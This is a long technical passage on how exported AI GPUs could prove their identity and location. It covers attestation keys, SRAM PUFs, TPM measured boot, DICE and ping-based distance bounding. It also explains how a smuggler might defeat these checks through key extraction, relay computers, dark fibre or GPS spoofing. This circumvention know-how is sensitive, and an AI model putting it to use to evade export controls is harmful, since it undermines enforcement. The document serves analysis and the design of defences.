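AMD uses a similar scheme for its server CPUs. *AMD Key Distribution Service*, a page from the internet standards body IETF, describes a certificate that covers one physical CPU and a particular set of AMD firmware, and a chain linking that certificate to AMD's root. The certified key therefore belongs to a particular combination of chip and firmware, as Nvidia's Attestation Key does.

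AMD has published less detail about its AI GPUs. It lists "device-level attestation" among the security features of Helios, its rack-sized AI system built around MI455X GPUs. AMD's *SPDM Attestation* says more about signed measurements and reference values, but it covers the MA35D, a video-processing card. SPDM is an industry standard for the messages that components use to identify themselves and report measurements, and Nvidia's GPUs use it too. A common message format would make it easier to write one verifier for several makers' chips, though each maker would still have to supply its own certificates and reference values.

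Organisations other than the maker can also vouch for a chip. The Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes designs for data-centre hardware, has a specification under which another organisation can issue its own certificate for a key in the device. Nvidia's ConnectX-8 network card already has room for customers' certificate chains next to Nvidia's, according to Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*. An export authority could in principle use the same arrangement to certify the GPUs it has licensed. It would then keep its own list of valid and revoked chips, but it would need access to each GPU before export, or a trustworthy record from the factory.

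### Where the chip can keep its key

All of this fails if the owner can copy the private key. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system for attesting how AI models were trained and run, notes that remote attestation needs a root of trust that can store and use a private key securely, which implies some hardware support. Designers can put the key in three main places.

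*Fuses* are tiny elements in the silicon that the factory can change once and nobody can change back. Nvidia's GPUs use them. A key stored in fuses needs no battery and survives any software update, and an attacker can't replace it with another GPU's key. But the fuse pattern remains in the silicon when the power is off, so a laboratory can open the chip and look for it. A designer can make this harder by encrypting the key, so that the attacker also has to find a second secret elsewhere in the circuit.

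*Protected memory* is rewritable storage that only a security processor can read. It lets the chip erase the key quickly when a sensor detects tampering. However, the manufacturing processes for the fastest chips usually don't allow rewritable long-term memory on the same silicon, so the key may end up in a separate component. For example, Nvidia's *Switch System Attestation View* places the GB200 switch tray's identity keys in internal or external roots of trust or in a trusted platform module, a standard security component. A key in a separate component identifies that component directly, and the processor next to it only indirectly. If the fifth GPU's identity were in a small chip on its circuit board, a technician could try to unsolder that chip and leave it in Singapore.

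The third option is for the chip to derive its key at each start-up from the random variation in a physically unclonable function (PUF), instead of storing the key. This protects against an attacker who opens the chip while it is off and looks for a stored key. The key is still exposed while the chip is using it, because an attacker can record the power consumption, induce faults or exploit a mistake in the firmware. The owner of a GPU can turn it on at any time to carry out these attacks.

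| Location of the key | Main protection | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fuses | The owner can't change the key or move it by software | The key is still in the silicon when the power is off |
| Protected memory | The chip can erase the key quickly | The memory may be in a separate, removable component |
| PUF | There is no stored key to find when the power is off | The key exists inside the chip during use |

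Wherever the designer stores the key, giving every GPU a different one limits the damage if a key is extracted. A laboratory that takes a month to extract one GPU's key gains only that GPU's identity and must start again for the next. A firmware flaw would be much worse, because the same program might then extract the keys of thousands of GPUs in an afternoon.

### How an SRAM PUF produces the same key every time

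The most common type of PUF uses *static random-access memory* (SRAM), the fast memory found in almost every processor. An SRAM cell stores one bit in two small circuits that hold each other in opposite states. When the power comes on, the cell settles to a 0 or a 1 before any data is written to it. Tiny manufacturing differences between the two circuits, which are designed to be identical, usually tip the cell the same way each time. A few thousand cells together give a pattern that differs from chip to chip and that even the manufacturer can't choose.

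The pattern is not perfectly stable. Some cells are so evenly balanced that heat or electrical noise can tip them either way, and ageing shifts others. The key must be exactly right, because one wrong bit produces a completely different key pair. The chip therefore needs error correction, and the correction data must not reveal the key.

A toy example with one secret bit and five cells shows how this can work. Suppose the cells start up as 10110 in the factory and the chip picks the secret bit 1. It repeats the bit five times to get 11111 and compares this with the cells, writing 0 where they agree and 1 where they differ. The result, 01001, is the *helper data*, which the chip can keep in ordinary memory.

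When the chip starts up a year later, the third cell has flipped, so the pattern is 10010. The chip reverses each bit where the helper data has a 1 and gets 11011. Four of the five bits are 1, so the chip takes the majority value and correctly recovers the secret bit as 1.

An attacker who reads the helper data learns very little. The data 01001 could come from a secret 1 with cells 10110 or a secret 0 with cells 01001. If each cell is equally likely to tend toward 0 or 1, the attacker can only guess. If most cells on a production line tend toward 1, the attacker can guess more accurately, so designers have to measure this bias and compensate for it.

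Five cells per bit would be far too few in practice. If each cell has a probability *p* of starting up wrongly, and the chip uses an odd number *n* of cells for each bit, the majority is wrong with probability

P = Σ C(*n*, *i*) *p*^*i* (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *i*), summed from *i* = (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*,

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* cells out of *n*. With *p* = 10% and *n* = 5, this is about 0.9% per bit. A 256-bit secret would then contain at least one error at 89% of start-ups. With 25 cells per bit, the chance of an error anywhere in the secret falls to about 1 in 24,000, and the whole pattern takes up only 800 bytes of memory. Real designs use more efficient codes than simple repetition. They also have to work in a hot server after years of use, when *p* may be higher than it was in the factory.

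Once the chip has recovered the 256 bits, it can generate its key pair from them. The same bits always give the same pair, so the certificate from the factory remains valid.

"Unclonable", like "tamper-proof", is an overstatement. Manufacturing a second chip with the same start-up pattern is very hard, but an attacker only needs a copy of the final private key.

### What a valid signature establishes

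When the fifth GPU passes every check, the verifier knows that someone with access to its key produced an answer after the nonce was sent. If the key is still only inside the GPU, the verifier also knows that the GPU is genuine and that the firmware and settings it measured match Nvidia's list. Nvidia advertises attestation as confirmation that systems are "authentic, unmodified, and operating as intended", but "unmodified" goes too far because the 64 hashes describe firmware and settings, and attaching a thin wire to the silicon would change none of them.

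The signature doesn't show where the GPU is. Intel's instructions require the driver to run on the same server as the GPU, but that server can be anywhere with an internet connection. The cloud company could leave a cheap computer in Singapore that forwards each nonce to Shenzhen and returns the GPU's answer. Every signature would be genuine, and the only trace might be a slight delay.

Nor does it show who is using the GPU, because the report contains nothing about the customer.

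Most seriously, the signature can't show that the key is still only in the GPU, and Nvidia's additional checks don't change this. If the cloud company had a copy of the fifth GPU's Device Identity Key, it could generate an Attestation Key on a laptop, sign a certificate for it with the copied key, and fill in a report with the correct hashes, which Nvidia supplies to anyone running a verifier. The laptop would then pass all five steps. Nvidia can't fix this with an update, because the key is in the fuses. It can only revoke the GPU's certificate, and it has to discover the theft first.

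Gu and colleagues explain that opening a modern GPU to probe its wiring is difficult and likely to destroy it, which is one reason the design does not cover such attacks. Chantasantitam and colleagues also exclude physical attacks, including swapping one GPU for another. These limits are reasonable for a customer who rents from a large cloud provider with a reputation to protect, but less so when the owner may be a smuggler. Nvidia might notice a copied key if it were used to answer from two places at once, but the smuggler can avoid that by letting only the laptop answer and never asking the GPU in Shenzhen to identify itself.

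## What can a trusted platform module add, and what can it not do?

A GPU's attestation report leaves out most of the server around the GPU, including the driver and the program that sends the report to the verifier. A *trusted platform module* (TPM) can cover that part. This standardised security component, usually on the server's motherboard, holds keys, records what software started and signs reports about it. With a TPM in the Singapore server, a verifier could detect an altered driver. But the cloud company could ship the eight GPUs to Shenzhen and leave the motherboard in Singapore, where its TPM would answer every challenge.

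The Trusted Computing Group, an industry body, maintains the TPM standard. Its *TPM 2.0 Library* lists a March 2026 version as the latest, and the 2015 version is also an international standard, ISO/IEC 11889. The specification is called a "library" because makers of servers, laptops or cars choose the functions they need from it.

### The endorsement key and the attestation key

Every TPM has an *endorsement key* (EK), a key pair unique to that module, and the manufacturer normally issues a certificate for it. The private key never leaves the TPM. The Trusted Computing Group's *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2019) recommends that updates to the TPM's own firmware preserve the EK, so the module keeps its identity.

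The EK identifies a TPM much as the Device Identity Key identifies an Nvidia GPU, but the TPM doesn't normally sign reports with the EK, because anyone who received them could then tell that they came from the same computer. Instead, the TPM creates a separate *attestation key* (AK) for signing, and it can create several.

The verifier must then confirm that a given AK is inside a genuine TPM. It encrypts a random secret with the EK's public key and attaches an identifier for the AK. The TPM releases the secret only if it also holds that AK. Receiving the correct secret therefore shows that both keys are in the same module, and the verifier can issue a certificate for the AK.

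### How a TPM records what started

Secure boot stops unapproved firmware from running. A TPM supports a different method, *measured boot*, which lets any software run but keeps a record of it. The record is in *platform configuration registers* (PCRs), small pieces of memory that return to a fixed starting value, normally zero, when the server restarts. Software can't write a value of its choice into these registers. It can only *extend* them:

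new value = hash(old value ‖ new measurement)

The symbol ‖ means the two numbers are joined end to end. The measurement is a hash of the software about to start.

Real hashes are too long to work through by hand, so suppose a PCR holds only two digits and the "hash" is the remainder after division by 83. The server's firmware measurement is 95, and the GPU driver's is 40.

1. The PCR starts at 00. Joining the firmware's measurement to it gives 0095, which leaves a remainder of 12. The PCR now holds 12.
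2. Joining the driver's measurement to 12 gives 1240, which leaves a remainder of 78. The PCR now holds 78.

An altered driver would have a different measurement, say 52. The second step would then give 1252, and the PCR would end at 07. Reversing the order of the original measurements would also change the result, to 28.

The owner might try to hide the altered driver by extending the PCR once more with a number that brings it back to 78. This is easy with the toy hash, because extending 07 with 42 gives 0742, which leaves 78. With a real 256-bit hash, finding such a number would take about 2^256 attempts, which no computer could make.

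The TPM only responds to commands and doesn't inspect software itself, so each program has to measure the next one before starting it. The first program in the motherboard's firmware is therefore part of the root of trust. If an attacker replaced it with one that always reported 95 and 40, the PCR would end at 78 whatever the server was running.

### One quote, from challenge to verdict

A signed report of PCR values is called a *quote*. If the Singapore server is running the altered driver, a check would go like this:

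1. The verifier sends a nonce and a list of the PCRs it wants to see.
2. The server passes the request to its TPM. The TPM uses the AK to sign a message that contains the nonce, a hash of the PCR values and a count of its restarts.
3. The server returns the quote, the AK's certificate and an *event log*, which is an unsigned list of all the measurements.
4. The verifier checks the certificate, the signature and the nonce.
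5. It repeats the extensions in the log, starting from zero. The log lists 95 and 52, which give 07. This matches the quote, so the log is complete and in the right order.
6. It looks up each measurement in a list of approved software. The list doesn't include 52, so the server fails.

The log doesn't need a signature. If the owner changed 52 to 40, the verifier would get 78 in the fifth step while the quote still showed 07.

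Cloud companies already offer this kind of check. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* explains how a customer can get a quote from a virtual machine and send it to Google's verification service, which returns a token if the quote passes. BlindLlama's *Trusted Platform Modules (TPMs)* describes an AI service that gives its users a file containing a quote and the certificates needed to check it. The user's software checks the file before opening a secure connection to the server. Even the service's administrators can't copy the AK, though users have to trust the cloud provider that certified it.

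### Sealed secrets and counters

A TPM can also *seal* a secret, which means encrypting it so that the TPM releases it only while chosen PCRs hold specified values. If the manufacturer seals a licence key to the value 78, a server with the altered driver can't obtain the key. However, a legitimate driver update also changes the measurement, so an honest owner who installs one without preparation loses access too. TPM 2.0 can avoid this by accepting new sets of values signed by a chosen authority, such as the manufacturer.

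A TPM can also keep a *monotonic counter*, a number that can go up but never down. Suppose a licence allows 1,000 hours of use and the server keeps the running total in an ordinary file. The owner could copy the disk after 10 hours and restore the copy after 900, which would reset the total to 10. Restoring the disk doesn't affect a counter inside the TPM, and the TPM can sign the current value for a verifier. The TPM doesn't measure use itself, though, so the approved software has to be running and increase the counter every hour.

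### Where the TPM sits

The several kinds of trusted platform module (TPM) differ greatly in physical protection. The Trusted Computing Group's *Trusted Platform Module 2.0*, a short introduction to the standard, ranks discrete TPMs as the most secure and gives a car's brake controller as an example of where one might be necessary.

| Type | Where it sits | Physical protection |
|---|---|---|
| Discrete | In its own chip, on the motherboard or a small plug-in card | Built to resist probing, freezing and other sophisticated attacks |
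| Integrated | Inside a chip that also does other work | Hardware that resists software bugs, but no designed tamper resistance |
| Firmware | In protected code on the CPU | None of its own |
| Virtual | In software that provides a separate TPM to each virtual machine | None of its own |

The archived Wikipedia article *Trusted Platform Module* says that Intel has put integrated TPMs in some of its chipsets, and that Intel, AMD and Qualcomm have made firmware TPMs. A server's specification may therefore list "TPM 2.0" without indicating how well the TPM would protect its keys from a laboratory attack.

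Virtual TPMs are the least suitable for export controls. They usually depend on the *hypervisor*, the program that divides a server into virtual machines, and the Singapore cloud company controls the hypervisor on its own servers. Some newer designs run the virtual TPM inside a confidential virtual machine to reduce this dependence.

A discrete TPM is the hardest type to open, but the wires that carry measurements to it run across the motherboard, where the owner can reach them. If the TPM is on a plug-in card, the owner can also move it to another motherboard, so it does not necessarily identify a particular host.

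### What it adds to an exported server

A TPM gives the host an identity that is harder to move to another machine than a sticker. If the exporter had recorded each server's endorsement key, an inspector could have challenged the machines in the Super Micro case, and the alleged nonworking dummies could not have responded. But a smuggler who knew about the check could put a working motherboard in each dummy and leave out the GPUs, which are by far the most valuable part.

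A TPM is more useful for checking the software that reports on the GPUs. Most GPUs can't carry out a location check alone, according to IAPS, so a program on the CPU has to handle the exchange and pass on messages that the GPU has signed. A TPM can show that the server started an approved version of that program. It can also fill a gap in Nvidia's attestation, which doesn't measure the driver on the CPU, if the operating system is set up to do so. On a typical Linux server, measured boot covers the kernel and the files needed to start it, but drivers that load later are measured only if the administrator turns on a further measurement function.

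A TPM could also hold a licence for the GPUs. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes "offline licensing", in which a chip performs operations only if it has a valid licence. The host's TPM could keep the licence key and count the hours of use, but the GPU itself would have to enforce the licence. If only the host's software enforced it, the owner could move the GPUs to a host that didn't run that software.

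TPMs might also help from outside the server. Avellar suggests that inspectors could watch data centres remotely through cameras that hold their own cryptographic identity, and identifies a commercial Axis model that contains a TPM. The inspector could then check that the video came from a particular camera, but not whether someone had put a false label on the server it shows.

### Prototypes

*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) presents a prototype that uses a TPM to confirm which company's data centre a server is in, although it covers the CPU and not a GPU. The prototype is meant to help people who send data to a confidential virtual machine. Intel's attestation shows these users what code is running on a genuine Intel processor, but not who has physical access to it. Physical access matters because researchers have attacked such processors by intercepting their memory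 traffic with equipment that cost under $1,000.

The design combines two signed reports. One comes from the confidential virtual machine and relies on Intel's certificates. The other is a TPM quote and relies on a certificate that the cloud provider issued for the TPM.

Asking for both reports would not be enough, because a dishonest operator could combine a genuine Intel report from a machine in its own basement with a genuine quote from a machine it rents in Google's data centre. Rezabek and colleagues call this a mix-and-match attack. To prevent it, a program inside the virtual machine links the reports cryptographically, and the verifier checks that both contain matching records of the same start-up. Intel's registers and the TPM's are arranged differently, so the verifier has to compare groups of them. For example, PCRs 2 to 5 correspond to a single Intel register that covers the operating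 system's kernel and start-up settings. PCR 0, which covers the virtual firmware, is not distinctive enough to link the reports by itself.

Rezabek and colleagues built the system on Google Cloud servers with Intel processors and report minimal performance overhead. They give a formal proof that it works even if the host's software is malicious, and say it counters six kinds of software attack, including forged measurements. It would not yet work with AMD's equivalent processors, which record measurements at launch but not afterwards.

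The prototype assumes that the data centre's owner is a neutral third party that would lose too much business by attacking its own machines. This is plausible for Google, but it fits export controls badly. In Singapore, the cloud company is the suspect, and under this design it would also certify the TPMs. The method could still help a customer show that its workload is running in the data centre of a large, well-known provider. But to establish where a server is, an export authority would mostly have to decide whether to trust its owner.

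The IETF's *V-GAP* (2026), a draft standard for geofencing, combines TPM attestation, satellite positioning and mobile-network identities. A TPM can sign a satellite position but can't check whether it is true. IAPS says faking GPS signals can cost as little as $200.

In the GPU demonstration that policy papers usually cite, the H100 proved its own identity while rented Google Cloud servers measured the delay, according to Transformer. A TPM wasn't needed to identify the GPU, though it could have shown that the relay software was genuine. TPMs also sign slowly, which is a disadvantage when the verifier measures distance by time.

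### The GPUs can leave the TPM behind

The main limit on TPMs is that a TPM on the motherboard identifies the motherboard, not the GPUs. Researchers have broken several kinds of TPM, but even a perfect one would have this limit. In a typical eight-GPU server, the H100s sit on a separate board that a technician can disconnect from the host. If the cloud company sent that board to Shenzhen, the host in Singapore could still start the same approved software and produce a valid quote.

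The approved software could check for the GPUs and stop if it didn't find them. Since a serial number is easy to fake, the software would need to have each GPU answer a challenge using its own key. The evidence about the GPU would then come from the GPU itself, and the TPM would only show that the approved software collected it.

This problem is smaller when the CPU and GPUs are hard to separate. IAPS notes that the two can't be far apart in newer AI chips that place them side by side. Nvidia's GB200, for example, puts one CPU and two GPUs on the same module. Anyone who wanted to ship only the GPUs would have to take the module apart.

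A TPM is also passive, so it can't shut anything down. *5G CATS* (2026) proposes a separate security chip that would determine its location through the 5G mobile network and could act against a device outside its permitted region. This chip would be closer to a usage control than a TPM is, but like a TPM, it would have to be very hard to separate from the GPU.

### When "TPM" doesn't mean a TPM

Policy papers often use "TPM" loosely for any protected key storage inside an AI chip. IAPS says a GPU's identity certificates would be stored in "on-chip Trusted Platform Modules", and Avellar suggests keeping each GPU's secret key in "a trusted platform module (TPM) or similar solution". Neither is referring to the TPM on the motherboard. Nvidia's H100 has a key in its fuses and a built-in root of trust, which perform some of a TPM's functions, but Nvidia doesn't present them as a TPM that follows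 the Trusted Computing Group's specification.

An ordinary server with a TPM on its motherboard might satisfy a law or licence condition that required only "a TPM", even though its GPUs would be no easier to trace. A better rule would require a protected identity key inside the same package as the AI processor and specify which attacks the key must withstand.

### Joint attestation

One way to connect a GPU with its host is to verify both in a single workflow, as an Intel service can do for a confidential virtual machine and its Nvidia GPUs. Google Cloud also documents a separate GPU check, in which the user generates a new 32-byte nonce for the GPU. Valid signatures on two separate reports don't show that the GPU and the host are in the same building.

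A stronger version would put the GPU's report into the TPM's record. The approved software on the host would get a fresh report from the fifth GPU, extend a PCR with the report's hash, and then request a quote from the TPM. The verifier would learn that this software, on this host, had just received a report signed with the fifth GPU's key.

The owner could still fill the fifth GPU's slot with a device that forwards the request to Shenzhen, and the software would detect the delay only if it enforced a strict time limit.

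Joint attestation has little effect on repair or resale. If a technician replaces a GPU, the next report contains the new GPU's identity, and a buyer of a used server can run the check again. It burdens daily operation more, especially for the H100, because Nvidia documents attestation for that generation only in confidential mode.

### A registry of paired identities

An export authority could also keep a registry that links each host to its GPUs. The entry for the Singapore server would contain the TPM's EK and the public keys of eight GPUs. If the fifth GPU later appeared with a different host, or the host reported only seven GPUs, the authority could ask why.

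A *platform certificate*, a format the Trusted Computing Group has already defined, could supply the first entry. It describes where a computer's roots of trust came from and which components the computer contains. The server manufacturer could sign one before export, so the authority would not have to rely on the first buyer's description.

Every repair would then require an update. Avellar cites a study of 1,056 A100 and H100 GPUs at an American supercomputing centre, which replaced about 0.45% of them a year. At that rate, a company with 16,000 GPUs would have to report about 72 replacements a year. Replacing a motherboard would usually change the TPM too, and break its link to all eight GPUs. A large data centre could manage this many reports, but if the chips needed approval to run, a delay in approving the new pairing could leave an expensive server idle.

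To stop owners from reporting smuggled GPUs as failed, the authority could require them to return failed GPUs to the manufacturer, but this would be difficult for owners that currently destroy or resell faulty parts.

Resale would be harder to track than repair, because the buyer and seller would both have to report it, perhaps from different countries. The location system IAPS proposes includes reports of resale and decommissioning. Avellar warns that covering re-exports from third countries would need cooperation from foreign governments and companies, which may not be available everywhere. BIS can't build the registry from its current records alone, because they show how many chips an exporter has shipped over time and not what a data centre contains now.

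The registry could identify GPUs by small manufacturing differences that affect the timing of their calculations, instead of by their keys. Tee and Happel (2026) tested this method on 24 H200s in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*. They recognised the right GPU 98.8% of the time from one measurement and 100% of the time from the better of two. A stolen key would not be enough to imitate a GPU in such a system. But the sample was small, and Tee and Happel have yet to show that the measurements stay stable through transport, restarts and changes in temperature.

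### A root of trust inside the GPU

The most direct solution is to give the GPU its own equivalent of the relevant TPM functions, so that the evidence stays with the chip when it is moved. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* points out that a location check requires only that a device can reliably prove its identity. The check doesn't need the full flexHEG design, though better physical protection for the key would make the result more trustworthy.

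The *Device Identifier Composition Engine* (DICE), another Trusted Computing Group standard, is one way to build this. It needs much less hardware than a TPM. The chip contains a permanent secret, *S*₀, that only the first program can read. Before starting the next piece of firmware, the first program calculates a new secret:

*S*₁ = f(*S*₀, hash(firmware))

Here f is a one-way function, so nobody can work backwards from *S*₁ to *S*₀. The first program then blocks access to *S*₀ until the next restart and passes *S*₁ to the firmware. The firmware can repeat the step for the next program, and each program can derive a signing key from its own secret.

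If someone alters the firmware, its hash changes, and so do *S*₁ and every key derived from it. A TPM keeps the same AK and signs a record of the code that ran at startup, while in DICE the key itself depends on that code. Nvidia's Attestation Key follows much the same principle.

*Caliptra* is an open-source design for a root of trust that chip makers can build into data-centre processors, including GPUs. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia started the project through the Open Compute Project. Caliptra uses DICE to derive identities and sign measurements. Outsiders can inspect the design, but an export authority would still need evidence that the finished chip matched it.

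Repair is simple with this approach. A replacement GPU has its own identity and certificate, and the host's motherboard can change without affecting either. But if the root of trust fails, nobody can replace it separately, and the owner may have to discard a $25,000 GPU that otherwise works.

Resale is also simple, because the factory identity stays with the chip. Caliptra also lets an owner add random data to the fuses to create a second, local identity for its own use. An export authority should rely on the factory identity, because the owner decides when the local one changes.

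A new root of trust can't be added to a GPU that has already left the factory. Transformer reports that major changes to a chip's architecture typically take two to three years. In the meantime, the authority would have to use whatever identity keys existing GPUs contain, perhaps with joint attestation or a registry. Building the key into the GPU doesn't prevent the owner from extracting it.

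## How does proof of identity become evidence of location?

A relay computer in Singapore can forward challenges to a GPU that has been moved to Shenzhen, but the replies take longer because Shenzhen is about 2,600 km away. Ping-based location verification uses the response time to calculate the farthest away the chip could be.

### One timed challenge

IAPS has set out how this could work for AI chips. It calls the trusted servers *landmarks*, and suggests renting them from cloud providers. With a landmark in Singapore, a check of the fifth GPU would go roughly like this:

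1. The landmark picks a fresh nonce, notes the time and sends the nonce to the server that should contain the GPU.
2. The server's CPU passes the nonce to the GPU.
3. The GPU signs the nonce with its private key, and the CPU sends the signature back.
4. The landmark notes when the answer arrives.
5. The verifier checks the certificate, the signature and the nonce. If any of them is wrong, the timing is worthless.
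6. The verifier converts the round-trip time into a maximum distance.

The landmark repeats the measurement about 20 times and keeps the shortest time, which gives the most accurate limit because internet congestion can only slow an answer down. Other landmarks can then challenge the same GPU. According to Transformer, IAPS estimates that a worldwide network would need 100 to 500 landmarks at roughly $25,000 a year each.

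### The distance bound

Let *d* be the distance between the landmark and the chip, *v* the speed of the signal and *T* the measured round-trip time. The signal has to travel at least 2*d*, which takes at least 2*d*/*v*. Everything else that happens before the answer arrives, such as waiting in routers or computing the signature, adds to *T*. Therefore

2*d*/*v* ≤ *T*, and so *d* ≤ *vT*/2.

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. Each millisecond of round-trip time therefore corresponds to a distance of at most 100 km. If the answer arrives in 5 ms, whatever sent it is within 500 km of the landmark. An answer from Shenzhen would take at least 26 ms, even over a straight cable.

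Radio signals travel through air at almost 300 km per millisecond, so an owner with a chain of radio towers or a satellite link could respond faster than fibre allows. If a cautious verifier assumes this higher speed, the 5 ms response places the responder within 750 km, and a response from Shenzhen would still take more than 17 ms. The verifier also has to rule out closer parts of China, such as Hainan island, which is about 2,000 km from Singapore. At the higher speed, only a response in under about 13 ms excludes it.

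The cautious version can fail to verify honest chips, because real connections are slower than light in a straight line. IAPS describes data travelling from Moscow to a web server in New York by way of Stockholm, Munich, Stockholm again and Helsinki, covering 11,050 km between cities about 7,500 km apart. When it applied the vacuum speed to real ping times, it concluded that more than half of honest chips might fail to show that they were near enough. The failure rate depends heavily on where the landmarks are. A chip in Singapore should have little trouble answering a landmark in the same city within 13 ms, but it might often fail if the nearest landmark were in Tokyo.

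Using several landmarks narrows the area further. Each landmark's response time sets the radius of a circle around it, and the chip must be inside all the circles. Suppose a landmark in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km from Singapore, gets an answer in 4 ms. The chip must then be within 400 km of Kuala Lumpur as well as within 500 km of Singapore. One circle is enough for a smuggling check if it contains no forbidden territory.

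### Why delay can't bring a chip closer

The owner controls the server and its network connection, so it can delay an answer. If the GPU in Singapore answers after 30 ms instead of 1 ms, the circle grows to a radius of 3,000 km and includes Shenzhen. The owner can't make a GPU in Shenzhen appear closer than it is, because the GPU can't sign a nonce before receiving it.

A fast answer is therefore evidence that the chip is near the landmark, but a slow one doesn't show that the chip is far away, because the delay may come from smuggling, a congested network or an indirect route. IAPS suggests a fixed time limit, beyond which the verifier can't rule out that the chip is in a restricted country. The verifier would flag a chip only after consistently bad readings over hours or days.

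A missing answer is just as ambiguous. Avellar notes that a chip can't respond during shipping or storage. Some data centres also keep their servers off the internet for security, which O'Gara and colleagues list as an open problem. Investigators can still use silence to decide where to look. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, from rebuilding.tech, argues that a smuggler who disconnects the chips draws attention to them, while officials can spend less time on chips that keep answering.

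This one-sidedness applies only to methods that use delay as an upper limit on distance. Other methods treat each delay as an estimate of the distance and look for the point that best fits all the estimates. An owner can mislead these methods by delaying the answers to some landmarks more than others. IAPS cites experiments from 2010 in which attackers moved the apparent location by up to 1,000 km with a 74% chance of escaping detection.

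IAPS's own design is a compromise between the two. Its landmarks would regularly ping each other to measure how far a signal normally travels in a given time, then convert response times to maximum distances using a curve that covers about 95% of the measurements. The resulting circles are smaller than the physical limit allows, but a faster private connection can defeat them. Suppose that answers over the public internet usually take 45 ms between Singapore and Shenzhen, and the curve treats 30 ms as at most 1,800 km. A smuggler who rents *dark fibre*, an unused strand in an existing cable, might get an answer from Shenzhen to Singapore in 30 ms, which would make the chip appear to be within 1,800 km of Singapore and so outside China. At IAPS's rough rates of $100 to $1,500 per mile per month, the strand would cost between $160,000 and $2.4 million a month. A shell company with a few servers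 couldn't justify that, but a large AI developer with thousands of smuggled GPUs might. The strand wouldn't help against a strict limit of 13 ms.

An attacker could also hack the landmarks and falsify their clocks. IAPS cites work in which an attacker who controlled a third of the landmarks shifted the estimated location by about 700 km. IAPS favours the method in *BFT-PoLoc* (2024), by Sheng, Sevani and colleagues, which tolerates some dishonest participants.

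### Slow signatures weaken the bound

The landmark's clock keeps running while the GPU computes its signature. If signing takes 100 ms and the verifier makes no allowance for it, the distance bound grows by 200 km/ms × 100 ms / 2 = 10,000 km. Even if the GPU were in the same building as the landmark, the verifier could not rule out almost anywhere in Asia.

The obvious correction is to allow for the signing time. *Association-based Privacy Attacks in Wireless Protocols* (2026) gives the usual rule for accepting an answer, which is that the round trip must take no longer than

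*T*_max = 2*d*_max/*v* + *s*

where *d*_max is the greatest permitted distance and *s* is the time the device needs to process the challenge and reply. For a 500 km limit and a signing time of 100 ms, *T*_max is 105 ms. But this is safe only if nobody can make the chip sign faster. If the owner runs the GPU at a higher clock speed and gets a signature in 75 ms, an answer from Shenzhen can arrive after 101 ms and pass.

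An Intel firmware TPM tested in *TPM-FAIL* (2019) was even slower, taking around 200 ms per signature. Without a correction, that delay adds 20,000 km to the possible distance, about half the Earth's circumference, so the answer could have come from anywhere on Earth. A current GPU may well be much faster, but IAPS's design doesn't include a signing time for one. Setting a sensible time limit for the H100 requires measuring how long it takes to sign and how much an owner could speed that up.

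Variation in signing time matters as well as speed. *On the Root of Trust Identification Problem* (2020) rejects timed signatures for showing that a device is within about 30 cm, because signing times vary by far more than the few nanoseconds such a check allows. Location checks for export controls can allow more variation. A variation of 1 ms adds 100 km of uncertainty, which is acceptable in Singapore but not in a city near a restricted border.

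### Timing a quick reply and signing later

*Distance-bounding protocols*, which the cryptographers Stefan Brands and David Chaum introduced in the early 1990s, avoid the problem by leaving the signature out of the timed part. Engineers use them against thieves who relay the signals of contactless payment cards and car keys. Adapted to the fifth GPU, a simple version works like this:

1. The GPU picks a list of secret random bits and sends the landmark a *commitment*, a value that fixes the bits without revealing them.
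2. The landmark sends one random bit and starts its clock. The GPU compares it with the first secret bit and immediately returns 0 if they match or 1 if they differ. They repeat this for every bit on the list.
3. When the timed part is over, the GPU reveals its secret bits and signs a record of the whole exchange.

The comparison takes almost no time, and the signature can take 200 ms without affecting the distance bound. *Secure Positioning of Mobile Terminals with Simplex Radio Communication* describes the same principle, in which the verifier calculates the bound from the rapid exchange of bits.

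If the GPU is in Shenzhen, the computer in Singapore doesn't have the secret bits. It can wait for the GPU's response and answer too late, or guess each bit with a one in two chance of being right. With 20 bits, the chance of guessing them all is about one in a million. The computer could try to get the bits early by sending the GPU made-up challenges, but the GPU would then sign a record containing the wrong challenges, and the landmark would detect the mismatch.

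A later design by Gerhard Hancke and Markus Kuhn replaces the final signature with a secret key that both sides already share. Both calculate the correct replies from this key, so the landmark can check each reply itself. Over hundreds of kilometres, the GPU and the landmark don't need to send bits one at a time. They could agree on a temporary key during a slow, signed initial exchange. The GPU would then answer each timed nonce with a short code calculated from that key.

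A quick reply makes the distance bound tighter. *simTPM* (2019) applied distance bounding to a TPM on a phone's SIM card, with a time limit of 721 microseconds. Even if processing took all of that time, it would loosen the bound by only 72 km.

The GPU itself has to produce the timed replies. If the temporary key were in the host's memory, a CPU in Singapore could answer every ping while a GPU in Shenzhen did the signing. Nvidia's firmware would therefore have to keep the temporary key inside the GPU and reply to pings quickly.

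### GPS and internet addresses

Timing is an imprecise way to locate anything. Much more precise methods exist, but the owner can fake the signals or addresses they use.

| Method | Precision according to IAPS | Main weakness for export controls |
|---|---|---|
| GPS | About 3 to 100 m | Signals are easy to fake and weak indoors |
| Wi-Fi, mobile masts or internet address | About 50 to 500 m at best | The owner can imitate or redirect the signals |
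| Delay to landmarks | About 10 to 1,000 km | The area is large, and the chip must protect its key |

In one demonstration, University of Texas researchers used false GPS signals to steer an $80 million yacht off course, and its instruments did not detect the change. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) points out that GPS signals also often fail to get through data centre walls. An owner could install an outdoor antenna, but the verifier would then have to trust the cable from the antenna to the chip.

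An internet address is even less reliable, because a virtual private network (VPN) can make a server in Shenzhen appear to be in Singapore. But the VPN doesn't shorten the signal's path, and the detour through it makes a timed answer slower.

IAPS suggests that Galileo, the European satellite system, could play a supporting role, since it can authenticate its positioning signals. This might help near a restricted border, where a 100 km circle is too large.

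### How accurate it is in practice

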